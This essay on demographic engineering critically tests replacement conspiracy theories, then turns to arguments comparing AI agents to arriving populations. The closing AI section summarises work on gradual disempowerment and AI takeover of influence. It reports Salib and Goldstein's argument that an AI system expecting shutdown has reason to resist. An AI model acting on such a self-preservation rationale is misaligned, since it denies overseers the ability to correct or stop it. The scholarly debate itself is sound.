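Births cannot explain the 14-point rise that Hayward and Rosher report, because the Catholic share of the population barely moved over roughly the same period. Brexit, which most voters in Northern Ireland opposed, is a more likely cause. Catholics also do not vote as a bloc. About one in five would stay in the United Kingdom, while about one in twenty Protestants favours Irish unity, according to the University of Liverpool's *The Institute of Irish Studies/Sunday Times NI Survey May 2026* (2026).

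### Israel and the Palestinian territories

Leaders on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict have openly treated births as a source of power. In 1949 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, introduced a cash award for mothers of ten children. Many recipients were Arab women, and the government later dropped the award. From 1970 Israel paid extra child benefit to families in which someone had served in the army, which left out most Arab citizens. It phased out this extra benefit in the 1990s. Many writers attribute to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat the remark that the womb of the Arab woman was his strongest weapon.

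| Children per woman in Israel | Muslims | Jews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–64 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Some Israelis feared that these rates would end the Jewish majority. In 2003 Benjamin Netanyahu, then finance minister, warned that Israel could not remain both Jewish and democratic if its Arab citizens grew well beyond a fifth of the population. Arab members of parliament called the remark racist. Arab citizens still make up only about a fifth of the population. Muslim women had fewer children as they spent longer in school, and a cut in child benefit in 2003 reduced payments most for large families. Jewish birth rates rose, and about a million people arrived from the former Soviet Union after 1989. Most of these immigrants were adults who could vote almost at once.

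Average fertility in the West Bank and Gaza fell from about six children per woman in 1997 to 3.8 in 2017–19, despite the conflict and nationalist appeals to have more children. Roughly equal numbers of Jews and Arabs now live in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza combined. But Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the balance of power depends much more on borders and citizenship than on the size of the next generation.

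### Suppression in Xinjiang

China's government has cut the birth rate in Xinjiang much faster than any appeal for larger families has raised birth rates elsewhere. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) used official Chinese figures to show that the region's birth rate fell by nearly half, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019. In a region of about 25 million people, that means almost 200,000 fewer births a year. The fall was steepest in mostly Uyghur areas. In Hotan, which is 96 per cent Uyghur, the rate fell from 20.94 per thousand in 2016 to 8.58 in 2018.

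In 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang began enforcing family planning limits more harshly. The limits for Uyghurs stayed at two children in towns and three in the countryside, and a reform that year gave Han couples the same allowance. The authorities tripled the fine for extra children and treated breaches of the rules as a sign of religious extremism. Some counties had rules for sending offenders to the detention centres that China calls vocational training centres. In 2018 Xinjiang carried out 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32.1 in China as a whole. Several women told OHCHR that officials had forced them to have abortions or accept IUDs.

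China says the fall in births is a normal effect of urbanisation and modernisation, and that extremism had previously pushed women into early marriage and frequent childbirth. It also cites the growth of the Uyghur population between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, but most of that growth came before the fall in births, so it is not evidence against coercion. Urbanisation does lower birth rates, but it rarely halves them in two years. OHCHR accepted that earlier enforcement had been lax, which explains part of the drop, but concluded that coercion was also a likely cause. It had few interviews and no official data after 2019.

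The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, concluded in December 2021 that China's birth-control policy toward Uyghurs was genocide, because the Genocide Convention covers measures intended to prevent births within a group. The UN human rights office did not call the policy genocide, and China rejects the charge.

Governments struggle to raise birth rates for long. In 1966 Romania banned most abortions and restricted contraception, and the average rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7 within a year. By the early 1980s it had fallen back to about two because women had found ways around the ban. Romania applied the policy to all ethnic groups.

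### Why births are a slow and uncertain route to power

A hypothetical minority of 40,000 people lives beside a majority of 60,000 and has 14,000 fewer voters. If the minority doubles its births from 800 to 1,600 a year, it gains no extra voters for 18 years. It then gains 800 extra voters a year and needs another 17 or 18 years to close the gap, so parity takes about 35 years if nothing else changes. For the first 18 years, the minority has more children to feed and teach but no more adults to do it. The majority also has time to respond, for example by encouraging immigration or changing who can vote.

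Children may also grow up to reject their parents' religion or politics. In Northern Ireland's 2021 census, about 117,000 fewer people called themselves Protestant than had grown up Protestant, a loss of 14 per cent. For Catholics the loss was 7 per cent. A developer can try to design an AI system's preferences, but parents have much less control over a child's.

The birth rates of different groups have usually converged as incomes and schooling rose. *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* cites the view that Catholic families shrank towards the size of other families as fewer Catholics followed Church teaching on contraception. People who claim that Muslims in Europe will keep having very large families ignore this pattern.

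This evidence weakens the idea that groups use births as a weapon more than it weakens Toft's theory of conflict. Lebanon's Muslims did not need a plan to outgrow its Christians, and the change helped cause a civil war because the division of power did not adjust. A government that fears a rival group's birth rate may act on that fear whether or not the births are part of a strategy.

### Kaufmann's exception

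The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that birth rates would not converge across all groups. Religious people have more children than secular people, and the strictest groups have the most. Moderate believers drift into unbelief, but strict groups keep most of their children by living apart, with their own schools and often their own language. He concluded that strict groups would make up a growing share of the population over several generations.

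A group's growth depends on both family size and the share of children who stay in the group. Only daughters bear the next generation, so the group's size changes each generation by a factor of roughly half its children per woman multiplied by the share who stay. At 2.5 children per woman, a group shrinks if more than a fifth of the children leave, while at 6.5 it keeps growing unless more than two thirds leave.

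*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, which checks Kaufmann's book against data up to about 2021, finds that most of the religious groups he used as examples have not kept growing as he expected. He had cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, based on growth of 30 per cent a decade, but the Church grew by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020. American evangelicals declined, especially among the young. The essay also points out that religious families in France have been larger than secular ones since the eighteenth century, yet France is now one of the less religious countries in Europe.

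The essay accepts two exceptions. The Amish and similar farming communities in North America still have about five children per woman. A reader's reply quotes an estimate by the researchers Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran that only 10 to 15 per cent of young Amish leave. At those rates the population more than doubles each generation, as long as families can find farmland, which is becoming expensive. Amish families that do not farm tend to have fewer children, and more of those children leave.

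The other exception is Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, who average about 6.5 children per woman. They prefer cities, so farmland does not limit their growth, and Kaufmann's argument fits them best. Their parties won 18 of the 120 seats in parliament in 2022 and have used their place in governing coalitions to defend funding for Haredi schools and the Haredi exemption from military service. Most other Israeli Jews object to the exemption, and the growth of the Haredim has changed the balance of power among Jews as well as between Jews and Arabs.

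## Telling engineered population change from replacement conspiracy theories

Governments have often moved people to change who holds power, so false claims that they are doing so can sound plausible. The best known is the Great Replacement, a theory the French writer Renaud Camus set out in two books in 2010 and 2011. He claims that elites are deliberately replacing the white peoples of Europe with non-Europeans, mostly Muslims, through immigration and differences in birth rates. Immigration has changed the population of many rich countries, but nobody has found evidence of such a plan.

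### Where the theory came from

Camus traces the idea to 1996, when he was editing a guidebook to a district in southern France and noticed that the people living in its old villages had changed. He calls the supposed organisers "replacists" and the immigrants "occupiers", a reference to the Nazi occupation of France. He has never defined the Great Replacement and says it needs no definition because it is a phenomenon rather than a concept.

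Before the idea was called the "Great Replacement", the nationalist writer Maurice Barrès argued in 1889 and 1900 that immigration and low birth rates were replacing the French. In the 1990s the American neo-Nazi David Lane accused Western governments of "white genocide", a theory whose believers usually blame Jews. Nicolas Lebourg and Jean-Yves Camus, French scholars who study the far right, argue that Renaud Camus's contribution was to drop the claim of a Jewish plot and describe a clash between Muslims and Europeans instead. Many of Renaud Camus's American followers have reintroduced that claim.

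Immigrants made up about 7 per cent of France's population in 1975 and about 11 per cent in 2024, and roughly a third of them were born in Europe. To describe this as a change of peoples within a generation, Camus has to count immigrants' descendants as foreigners, even those whose parents were born in France.

### The United Nations report

Believers often cite a United Nations report as proof of the supposed plan because its title contains the words "replacement migration". In demography, "replacement" means that each generation has enough children to take its parents' place. According to the United Nations' *New Report on Replacement Migration Issued by UN Population Division* (2000), replacement migration is the immigration a country would need to avoid the decline and ageing that low birth and death rates cause. The migrants would make up for a shortage of births.

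The United Nations Population Division's *Replacement Migration* calculated how many immigrants various countries would need between 2000 and 2050 to reach different goals. The most demanding was to keep the same number of working-age people (15 to 64) for each person aged 65 or over.

| Immigrants needed, 2000–2050 | To keep total population steady | To keep working-age population steady | To keep the ratio of workers to older people steady |
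|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.5 million | 5.5 million | 90 million |
| Japan | 17 million | 32 million | 524 million |
| South Korea | 1.5 million | 6.4 million | 5.1 billion |
| European Union | 47 million | 79 million | 674 million |

The numbers in the last column are so large because immigrants grow old too, so a country has to admit more and more of them to support the earlier arrivals. South Korea would have needed a number of immigrants equal to more than four fifths of the world's population in 2000. The Population Division called these numbers "totally unrealistic" and wrote that its scenarios were "not meant to be recommendations in any way". It calculated that most countries could get the same result by raising the upper limit of working age to about 75.

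Some early coverage left out these qualifications. Tarmann (2000), the editor of a population newsletter, wrote in May that the report had concluded that ageing "may require huge influxes of immigrants", and noted swift reactions across Europe and Asia. People later called the report a plan, but the UN has no power to admit anyone to a country. Japan would have needed about 343,000 immigrants a year to keep its population steady. It admitted far fewer for most of the next two decades, and its population has been falling since about 2008.

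### Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had posted a document online called "The Great Replacement" that dwelt on birth rates. That August another gunman killed 23 people at a shop in El Paso, Texas, after writing that he was responding to a "Hispanic invasion of Texas". In May 2022 a third gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had copied much of the Christchurch document and blamed Jews for organising the supposed replacement.

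Camus condemned the killings. Critics reply that if someone describes immigrants as an occupying army and compares their arrival to the Holocaust, as he has, some readers will conclude that violence is justified.

All three gunmen ignored the history of the places they attacked. The Christchurch killer was an Australian of European descent, and Europeans came to outnumber Māori in New Zealand within 18 years of the Treaty of Waitangi. Texas belonged to Mexico before American colonists took it. The historian A. Dirk Moses sees the theory as projection, in which Europeans fear that others will do to them what they did in their colonies.

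### How many people believe it

Survey results depend heavily on whether the question is about a population change, a worry about it or a plot behind it. In December 2021, 32 per cent of American adults agreed that a group was trying to replace native-born Americans with immigrants for electoral gain, and 29 per cent worried that immigration was costing native-born Americans their influence, according to AP-NORC's *Immigration Attitudes and Conspiratorial Thinkers* (2022). Only 17 per cent held both views in the same survey, which is the best estimate of how many Americans believed the full theory then.

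In April 2026 the polling centre asked only about the worry, and 32 per cent were very or extremely concerned (AP-NORC 2026). PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026) found that in February 2026 a third of Americans agreed that immigrants are "invading our country and replacing our cultural and ethnic background". Two thirds of Republicans agreed, compared with a tenth of Democrats. The statement mentions no plotters, so some people who agree with it may dislike the change without believing that anyone planned it. Agreement has stayed between 29 and 38 per cent since 2019 (PRRI 2026), so it is not clear that the theory has gained believers as it has become more prominent.

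*Britain Under Strain* (UKEDRC, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of British adults, in a survey of 4,094, said the Great Replacement was true. Belief ranged from 13 per cent of Green voters to 54 per cent of supporters of Reform UK, a party that campaigns against immigration. A third of the public supported "remigration", which means making migrants leave and, for some advocates, citizens born in the country too.

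Politicians in power now use similar language. In May 2025 the US State Department proposed an Office of Remigration. That December the Trump administration's National Security Strategy warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure" and that some NATO members would probably have non-European majorities within decades. The strategy blamed migration policy, among other things, but did not allege a secret plan. Britain's government, by contrast, refused Camus entry in April 2025.

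### "Population jihad" in India

Hindu nationalists in India have a similar theory, "population jihad", which holds that Muslims have many children to outnumber Hindus. Some versions add illegal migration from Bangladesh. In his Independence Day speech in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi blamed infiltrators for what he called a conspiracy to change India's demography, and announced a government mission to deal with it.

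Muslims have had larger families than Hindus in India for as long as reliable surveys have existed. The Muslim share of the population rose from 9.8 per cent in 1951 to 14.2 per cent in 2011. But birth rates have fallen faster among Muslims than among Hindus.

| Children per woman in India | Muslims | Hindus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 2005–06 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 2019–21 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

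In 2011, India had about 5.6 Hindus for every Muslim. If the birth rates of 2019–21 never changed, that ratio would fall by about 18 per cent each generation, and the two groups would be equal in size after nearly nine generations, or well over 200 years. Muslims are younger on average, which would shorten this somewhat, but the gap in birth rates is still closing, so the Muslim population may never catch up. Location sometimes affects birth rates more than religion does. Hindu women in Bihar, a poor northern state, have more children than Muslim women in Tamil Nadu, a richer southern one.

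### A six-part test

These questions separate a real programme from a rumour:

1. **Policy.** Is there a law, budget, order or other record of a policy that moves people or changes who counts?
2. **Authority.** Which government, company or organisation adopted it?
3. **Aim.** Did that authority say that it wanted to shift power between groups, or can someone prove that it did?
4. **Privileges.** Do newcomers get land, money, jobs or rights that incumbents lack?
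5. **Say.** Did the incumbents have no say in the decision?
6. **Effect.** Has anyone measured a change in the groups' size or power?

A case counts as demographic engineering only if the answers to the questions about policy, authority and aim are all yes. Privileges for newcomers can help to prove an aim that officials deny. The question about whether the incumbents had a say shows whether they consented. A scheme can still qualify if it had little effect, and Rhodesia's campaign to attract white immigrants is an example.

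Small schemes can stay hidden, but moving large numbers of people takes land, money and staff, and evidence usually comes out. Pierre Messmer's letter about New Caledonia and Xi Jinping's speeches about Xinjiang both became public. A plot to replace Europe's population would need dozens of rival governments to cooperate for half a century, so even if the plotters tried to hide it, the fact that no order or defector has surfaced is strong evidence against it.

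The table applies the test to a documented case, to the Great Replacement and to a disputed case in Malaysia.

| | South Tyrol, 1923–43 | Great Replacement | Sabah, 1970s–1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes, a published programme | No, only ordinary immigration laws | Partly, officials testified but no written order is known |
| Authority | Yes, Mussolini's government | No, unnamed "replacists" | Partly, registration officers, but who directed them is disputed |
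| Aim | Yes, to make the region Italian | No evidence | Alleged, to win elections |
| Privileges | Yes, jobs and housing | No, most immigrants have fewer rights than citizens | Yes, citizens' papers without the legal requirements |
| No say for incumbents | Yes, Italy was a dictatorship | No, voters choose the governments that set policy | Yes, officials acted in secret |
| Effect | Yes, Italian speakers rose from 3% to 34% | Populations have changed, but no one has linked this to a plot | Population changed greatly, effect on elections uncertain |

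### South Tyrol

Italy took South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking region in the Alps, from Austria after the First World War. In July 1923 Ettore Tolomei, a nationalist senator, announced 32 government measures to make it Italian. They included closing German schools and making it easier for Italians to move in and buy land. In the 1930s the government built an industrial zone in Bolzano, the main city, and housing for the Italians who came to work there.

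In the province of Bolzano, Italian speakers rose from 3 per cent of the population in 1910 to 34 per cent in 1961. Immigration was one cause. Another was a 1939 agreement with Hitler that made German speakers choose between moving to Germany and giving up their language, after which about 75,000 left. German speakers are still a majority in the province, though not in the city of Bolzano.

### Votes for papers in Sabah

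One of the best-supported allegations that a government gave newcomers citizenship for their votes comes from Sabah, on the island of Borneo. Sabah's population rose from about 650,000 in 1970 to 3.2 million in 2010, partly because Muslims fled there from a war in the southern Philippines. Local politicians alleged that officials ran a scheme called "Project IC", which gave Malaysian identity cards to Muslim immigrants. They said the aim was to help the Malay-led party that dominated the federal government against a state party supported mainly by indigenous Christians.

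In 2001 a High Court judge annulled the result of a 1999 state election in one constituency because non-citizens were on the voting roll. Former registration officers told a royal commission in 2013 that they had helped issue identity cards to tens of thousands of immigrants. The former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad said immigrants had become citizens lawfully. The commission concluded in 2014 that the scheme had probably existed in some form, but it blamed corrupt officials and criminal syndicates, not politicians.

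If officials sold the cards for money, this was large-scale fraud that may have changed elections unintentionally. If party leaders ordered the scheme, it was demographic engineering. The evidence for an organised scheme is good, but its aim remains unproven. A written order or credible testimony from someone close to the party's leaders could settle the question. Outsiders face a similar difficulty in Bahrain, whose government does not publish naturalisations by sect.

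### Why ordinary immigration fails the test

When an elected government admits workers, students, relatives and refugees, its policy is documented and may have a large measured effect. In 1965 the US Congress abolished immigration quotas that had favoured northern Europeans. Non-Hispanic whites were about 84 per cent of the population then and 58 per cent in 2020. Supporters of the 1965 law wanted to end discrimination and reunite families. Many of them wrongly predicted that it would hardly change the country's ethnic mix, but that error does not show that they intended the change.

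Immigrants under such policies usually start with fewer rights than citizens. Most cannot vote in national elections for years, and the government can deport them. They also don't vote as a bloc once they become citizens. Nearly half of Hispanic voters in the United States chose Donald Trump in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Democrats were importing a permanent majority. Similarly, the effect on power of AI agents, which some writers call "algorithmic immigrants", depends on whom they serve.

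The best objection is that voters often get more immigration than they consented to. Britain's Conservatives promised in 2010 to cut net migration below 100,000 a year, but it passed 900,000 in the year to mid-2023. Voters had good reason to feel misled, but they could remove the government, and did so in 2024. By mid-2025 net migration had fallen to about 200,000, largely because of rules the Conservatives had tightened before they lost. The people already living in Xinjiang or South Tyrol had no way to remove their governments.

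There is also some evidence of political motives. Andrew Neather, a former adviser to Britain's Labour government, wrote in 2009 that one purpose of its immigration policy had seemed to be to "rub the Right's nose in diversity". He later said there had been no plot. In January 2026 Spain's government approved a decree to give legal status to about 500,000 undocumented immigrants. Irene Montero, a leader of the left-wing party Podemos, then said she wanted "replacement of fascists, replacement of racists" and would seek citizenship and votes for immigrants. Podemos had left the government in 2023, and the decree did not give anyone the right to vote. If a government adopted her reasoning, the answer to the question of aim would become yes.

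The people who live in the place that a policy will change need a say in it, and a national election does not guarantee them one. Messmer led a democratic government, but the Kanaks were a tiny minority of the French voters who elected it. Al-Khasawneh and Hatano's effect test would classify many countries open to immigration as engineering their populations, because it does not distinguish admitting workers to fill a labour shortage from planning to outnumber a group.

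### When fear of replacement causes expulsion

The quotas that Congress abolished in 1965 were themselves demographic engineering. In 1916 the writer Madison Grant warned that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were displacing "Nordic" Americans. Grant later advised the congressman who led the campaign for the Immigration Act of 1924. The Act set each country's yearly quota at 2 per cent of the people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. About 200,000 Italians a year had come before the First World War, but Italy's quota was under 4,000. The Act also barred nearly all Asians. Senator David Reed, one of its sponsors, wrote that it would make America's racial composition permanent.

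Bhutan's rulers had a real precedent to fear in neighbouring Sikkim, where Nepali-speaking migrants and their descendants had become the majority, and where voters abolished the monarchy and joined India in 1975. Bhutan had a growing Nepali-speaking population in the south, and in 1988 officials began a census there under a strict new citizenship law. They demanded proof of residence in 1958, often a tax receipt from that exact year, and classed many people who could not produce it as illegal immigrants. After protests and arrests, about 100,000 people, roughly a sixth of the population, fled or were forced out to Nepal. Bhutan's government said most were illegal immigrants or had left voluntarily.

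In Myanmar the fear had much less basis. Nationalist monks warned for years that Muslims would take over the country by having large families and marrying Buddhist women. Muslims were 3.9 per cent of the population in the 1983 census and 4.3 per cent in 2014, including an estimate of uncounted Rohingya. Local authorities still limited Rohingya couples in northern Rakhine to two children. A 2015 law let officials tell women in chosen areas to wait three years between births. The government had already used its citizenship rules to take away the Rohingya's votes. In September 2017, as soldiers were driving hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job".

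## The comparison between AI agents and arriving populations, 2020 to 2026

AI companies publish their plans, unlike the supposed plotters behind the Great Replacement. OpenAI's charter says the company will try to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not mention changing who holds power, but since 2020 a growing number of philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have argued that AI could do so, and several of them compare AI systems to an arriving population.

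### Votes for copies

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is about digital minds, AI systems that are conscious or otherwise matter morally for their own sake. Researchers dispute whether any exist yet. Because software is quick to copy, digital minds could multiply as much in part of a human lifetime as people do in centuries. One million digital minds doubling every year would reach about 8 billion, roughly today's human population, in 13 years.

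If ordinary principles of equality gave each digital mind a vote, they would be an enormous majority and could rewrite the tax system and property law. Equal benefits could also impoverish humans. If a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, each gets $10,000. If 900 million digital minds join them with an equal claim, everyone gets $1,000. A digital mind might live well on that, because computing could cost far less than food and housing, but a person could not.

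Shulman and Bostrom were wary of declaring that only humans count, because people have defended the oppression of other humans in similar terms. They suggested asking whether a rule for AIs would be acceptable if applied to humans with the same abilities. If people could copy themselves without limit, elections would go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", and countries would probably change their constitutions to prevent it. One possible rule is that the creator and the copies share a single vote, so someone who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

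The sharing rule removes the reason to make copies for an election, but it becomes harder to defend as time passes. A copy that has lived its own life for thirty years and disagrees with its creator about everything would still have a thousandth of a vote because of how it began. New Caledonia's electoral roll similarly excluded people born there because of when their parents arrived.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must "either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They accept that two minds which differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status, but do not think this always requires the same treatment. The law might limit the political power of illegally made copies so that nobody gains by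 making them.

Regulating the creation of minds would mean inspecting private computers, since anyone could secretly copy minds on them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else. They also suggest that the humans already alive should keep a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, perhaps 10 per cent. This is a fixed group share like Lebanon's, and the harder problem is maintaining it once its beneficiaries are a small minority. In a 2020 paper, they proposed creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, but also asked whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent.

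### How many digital minds there could be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller, who works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He made one estimate from the likely uses of such systems and another from the likely supply of computer chips. His uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, so the true number could be a hundred times higher or lower. The United Nations expects a population of between 9 and 10 billion in 2050, so even billions of digital minds might not outnumber people.

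Shiller counted AI systems with traits that might lead people to treat them as minds, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they were conscious. He scored each system from one to three on five traits and squared the total, so a system with 10 points counts about twice as much as one with 7. In his middle forecast, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal assistants and computer game characters. Many of these would have no obvious reason to want political power, though the companies that run them might.

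The count also depends on what one mind is. If a single model on one group of computers acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds. The rule of one person, one vote assumes that officials can tell one person from another, so an electoral office would have to decide whether that means one vote or a hundred. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that this question has a clear answer for a system that can copy itself and later merge with its copies.

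### Losing influence without a takeover

AI systems might weaken people's influence even without votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose control of their societies through many small and individually reasonable decisions, whereas most earlier warnings about AI described a sudden seizure of power. People now influence governments and companies partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

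In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI systems do the work, wages will no longer fund most consumer spending. Firms have good reasons to replace workers with AI systems, which need no minimum wage or social security contributions. A firm that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't.

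Governments also depend on people, because citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The growing wealth of AI companies would also help them influence laws that might otherwise have slowed the process. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people are richer than before but have less and less say over what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper illustrates the milder one with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states that now surround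 them.

The comparison covers only culture, and it describes a result but not how it came about. Kulveit and colleagues need to show that competition alone can marginalise a population. The history of Indigenous peoples in North America does not show this, because disease, force and law marginalised them. The economic part of the argument is stronger because it depends on incentives that firms already have.

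### "AI immigrants"

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries would soon face a wave of "AI immigrants". He said they would bring benefits, such as better medical care, but would also take jobs, change the culture and might be loyal to a company or government abroad. He asked the leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. The same year Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, published a post titled *Artificial Immigrants*. Some people on the far right speak of "algorithmic immigrants", which applies the language of the Great Replacement to software.

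Harari compared leaders who rely on AI to the British rulers who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and then lost their country to them. Gildas, a British monk, wrote the oldest account in the sixth century, perhaps a hundred years after the events. He says that a "proud tyrant" and his council invited Saxons to fight raiders from the north, and that the Saxons complained about their supplies and rebelled. Two centuries later the monk Bede named their leaders as Hengist and Horsa, whom many historians regard as legendary. The hiring is plausible, since Roman rulers often paid foreign troops to defend their frontiers.

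But a mutiny by hired soldiers can explain only part of what happened. In 2022 a team led by Joscha Gretzinger published a study of ancient DNA, including samples from 278 people buried in England. Up to 76 per cent of the ancestry of early medieval people in the east and south came from the continental side of the North Sea. Women came as well as men, and the newcomers had children with local people. Men buried with weapons were as likely to be of local as of immigrant descent. This suggests that families migrated in large numbers over generations.

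The DNA cannot show who invited the first Saxons or how much killing took place. Mexico's loss of Texas is better documented, but neither story is one of purely peaceful displacement, because Mexico lost Texas through a war and Gildas describes the Saxon conquest as a war too.

### The law in December 2026

No country lets an AI system vote. In the United States, AI systems are legally property and cannot own anything or sign a contract in their own name. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar count a dozen states that have considered such bills since 2022. A 2026 declaration organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, goes further and says companies should not design systems that would deserve personhood.

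These state laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal them by a simple majority. They may also have a loophole. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company whose rules bind it to follow an AI system's decisions, then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, the company could own land and spend money on American election campaigns even though the AI system had no legal rights.

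### Adapting markets and elections

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that gradual disempowerment is as likely as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *Liberalism Forever*, Salib and Goldstein compare the prediction with Marx's forecast that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Wages rose instead, and democratic governments built welfare states. The two expect voters who lose their jobs to AI to demand a share of the profits, and to get it because most voters would be affected. People would still have money to spend, and firms would still compete for it.

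They also reject the claim that a state funded by AI profits would ignore its citizens. That claim comes from studies of oil states, particularly those of the economist Hazem Beblawi. His theory applies to a state that gets its income from abroad and needs only a few of its people to collect it. Citizens who own AI systems could withhold taxes or shut down production, much as workers go on strike. Even if one private company owned all the AI, its owners would be a tiny minority of voters, so the rest could tax it heavily or take it over.

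This reply is convincing about taxation, but it assumes that someone will carry out what the voters decide. Fiji's voters chose a government in 1987 and the army removed it a month later. If AI systems replaced most officials, police and soldiers, a majority could win an election and find that nobody would enforce its laws. Goldstein and Salib respond that AI systems with their own goals might also come into conflict with a country's leaders. That could limit a dictator's power without returning any to the voters.

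They agree with Shulman and Bostrom that elections are vulnerable to copying. They offer several possible remedies and do not choose between them:

- AI systems that exist to carry out a particular person's wishes would have no vote, because that person already has one.
- The law could cap the total share of votes that AI systems with their own goals may cast.
- The law could limit how many copies anyone makes, or require that new systems vary at random in their politics or hold basic liberal values.

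They think that many such rules would need constitutional protection so that an ordinary majority could not remove them.

A cap still leaves AI systems with a great deal of influence if they vote together. If they cast 20 per cent of all votes and support the same side in a two-way contest, that side needs just over 30 of the remaining 80 per cent to win, or just over 37.5 per cent of the human vote.

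| Cap on AI systems' share of all votes | Human support needed to draw level, if all AI votes go to one side |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% |

The rule about systems that merely serve someone else would also be hard to apply. A company that wanted more votes would have a reason to build agents that seem independent but share its preferences, so officials would need to judge an agent's real goals. Governments already struggle to determine human voters' loyalties, and most democracies rightly do not try. A complete ban on AI votes would be easier to enforce, but it would permanently exclude any AI systems that turn out to be persons.

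Salib and Goldstein are more willing to grant AI systems property than votes. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that present law encourages both people and AI systems to strike first. A company will want to shut down or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system that expects this has a reason to resist. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could profit from trading with each other for years, and fighting would put that income at risk.

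Peace of this kind lasts only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that people may still have something to sell even if AI systems are better at every task. If AI systems lack computer chips most, they could benefit from hiring people for jobs that would otherwise use up computing time. But if they lack energy most, which people also need to live, they would gain more by taking it for themselves.

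The article takes no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. Foreigners and foreign companies often have secure contracts in countries where they cannot vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trade. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, because unlimited copying could soon leave people outnumbered many times over.

### Whether a peaceful rise would be wrong

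Some writers think the comparison with displacement wrongly assumes that incumbents are entitled to remain in charge. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, distinguishes a violent takeover from one in which AI systems gain wealth and influence through lawful work and trade. He does not regard the second as wrong in itself, and compares it to one generation succeeding another. The economist Robin Hanson similarly describes advanced AI as a kind of descendant, and points out that descendants have always come to hold values that would have shocked their ancestors.

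Barnett and Hanson have a point, because people do not normally think a group is wronged just because others become richer or more numerous by fair means. Today's majorities are also not entitled to keep their share of the population forever. Barnett's company would profit from the future he defends, but that does not make his argument wrong.

The comparison with generations is weak because parents usually give up power as they age and die, to children they have raised, whereas AI systems could displace people in the middle of their lives. A change made "within the law" can also be unfair if the law itself is unfair. Māori sold much of their land through lawful contracts, under rules that settlers had written. A peaceful rise of AI systems would be easier to defend if people had agreed to the rules beforehand and could still change them.

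A different argument concerns what people might owe to AI systems. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an adult human's. She lives under laws she had no part in making, and cannot vote, own property or sign a binding contract. They argue that this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational being has an interest in having a say in the rules that govern it.

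Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a related conclusion without assuming that AI systems can feel anything. They use John Rawls's definition of a person as someone who can act on a sense of justice and can form and pursue an idea of a good life. They think a future AI system could do both, although no present system does. They do not conclude that it should have the same rights as a human, because political equality assumes beings who are roughly similar in power and cannot be in two places at once. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should live under one constitution or two.

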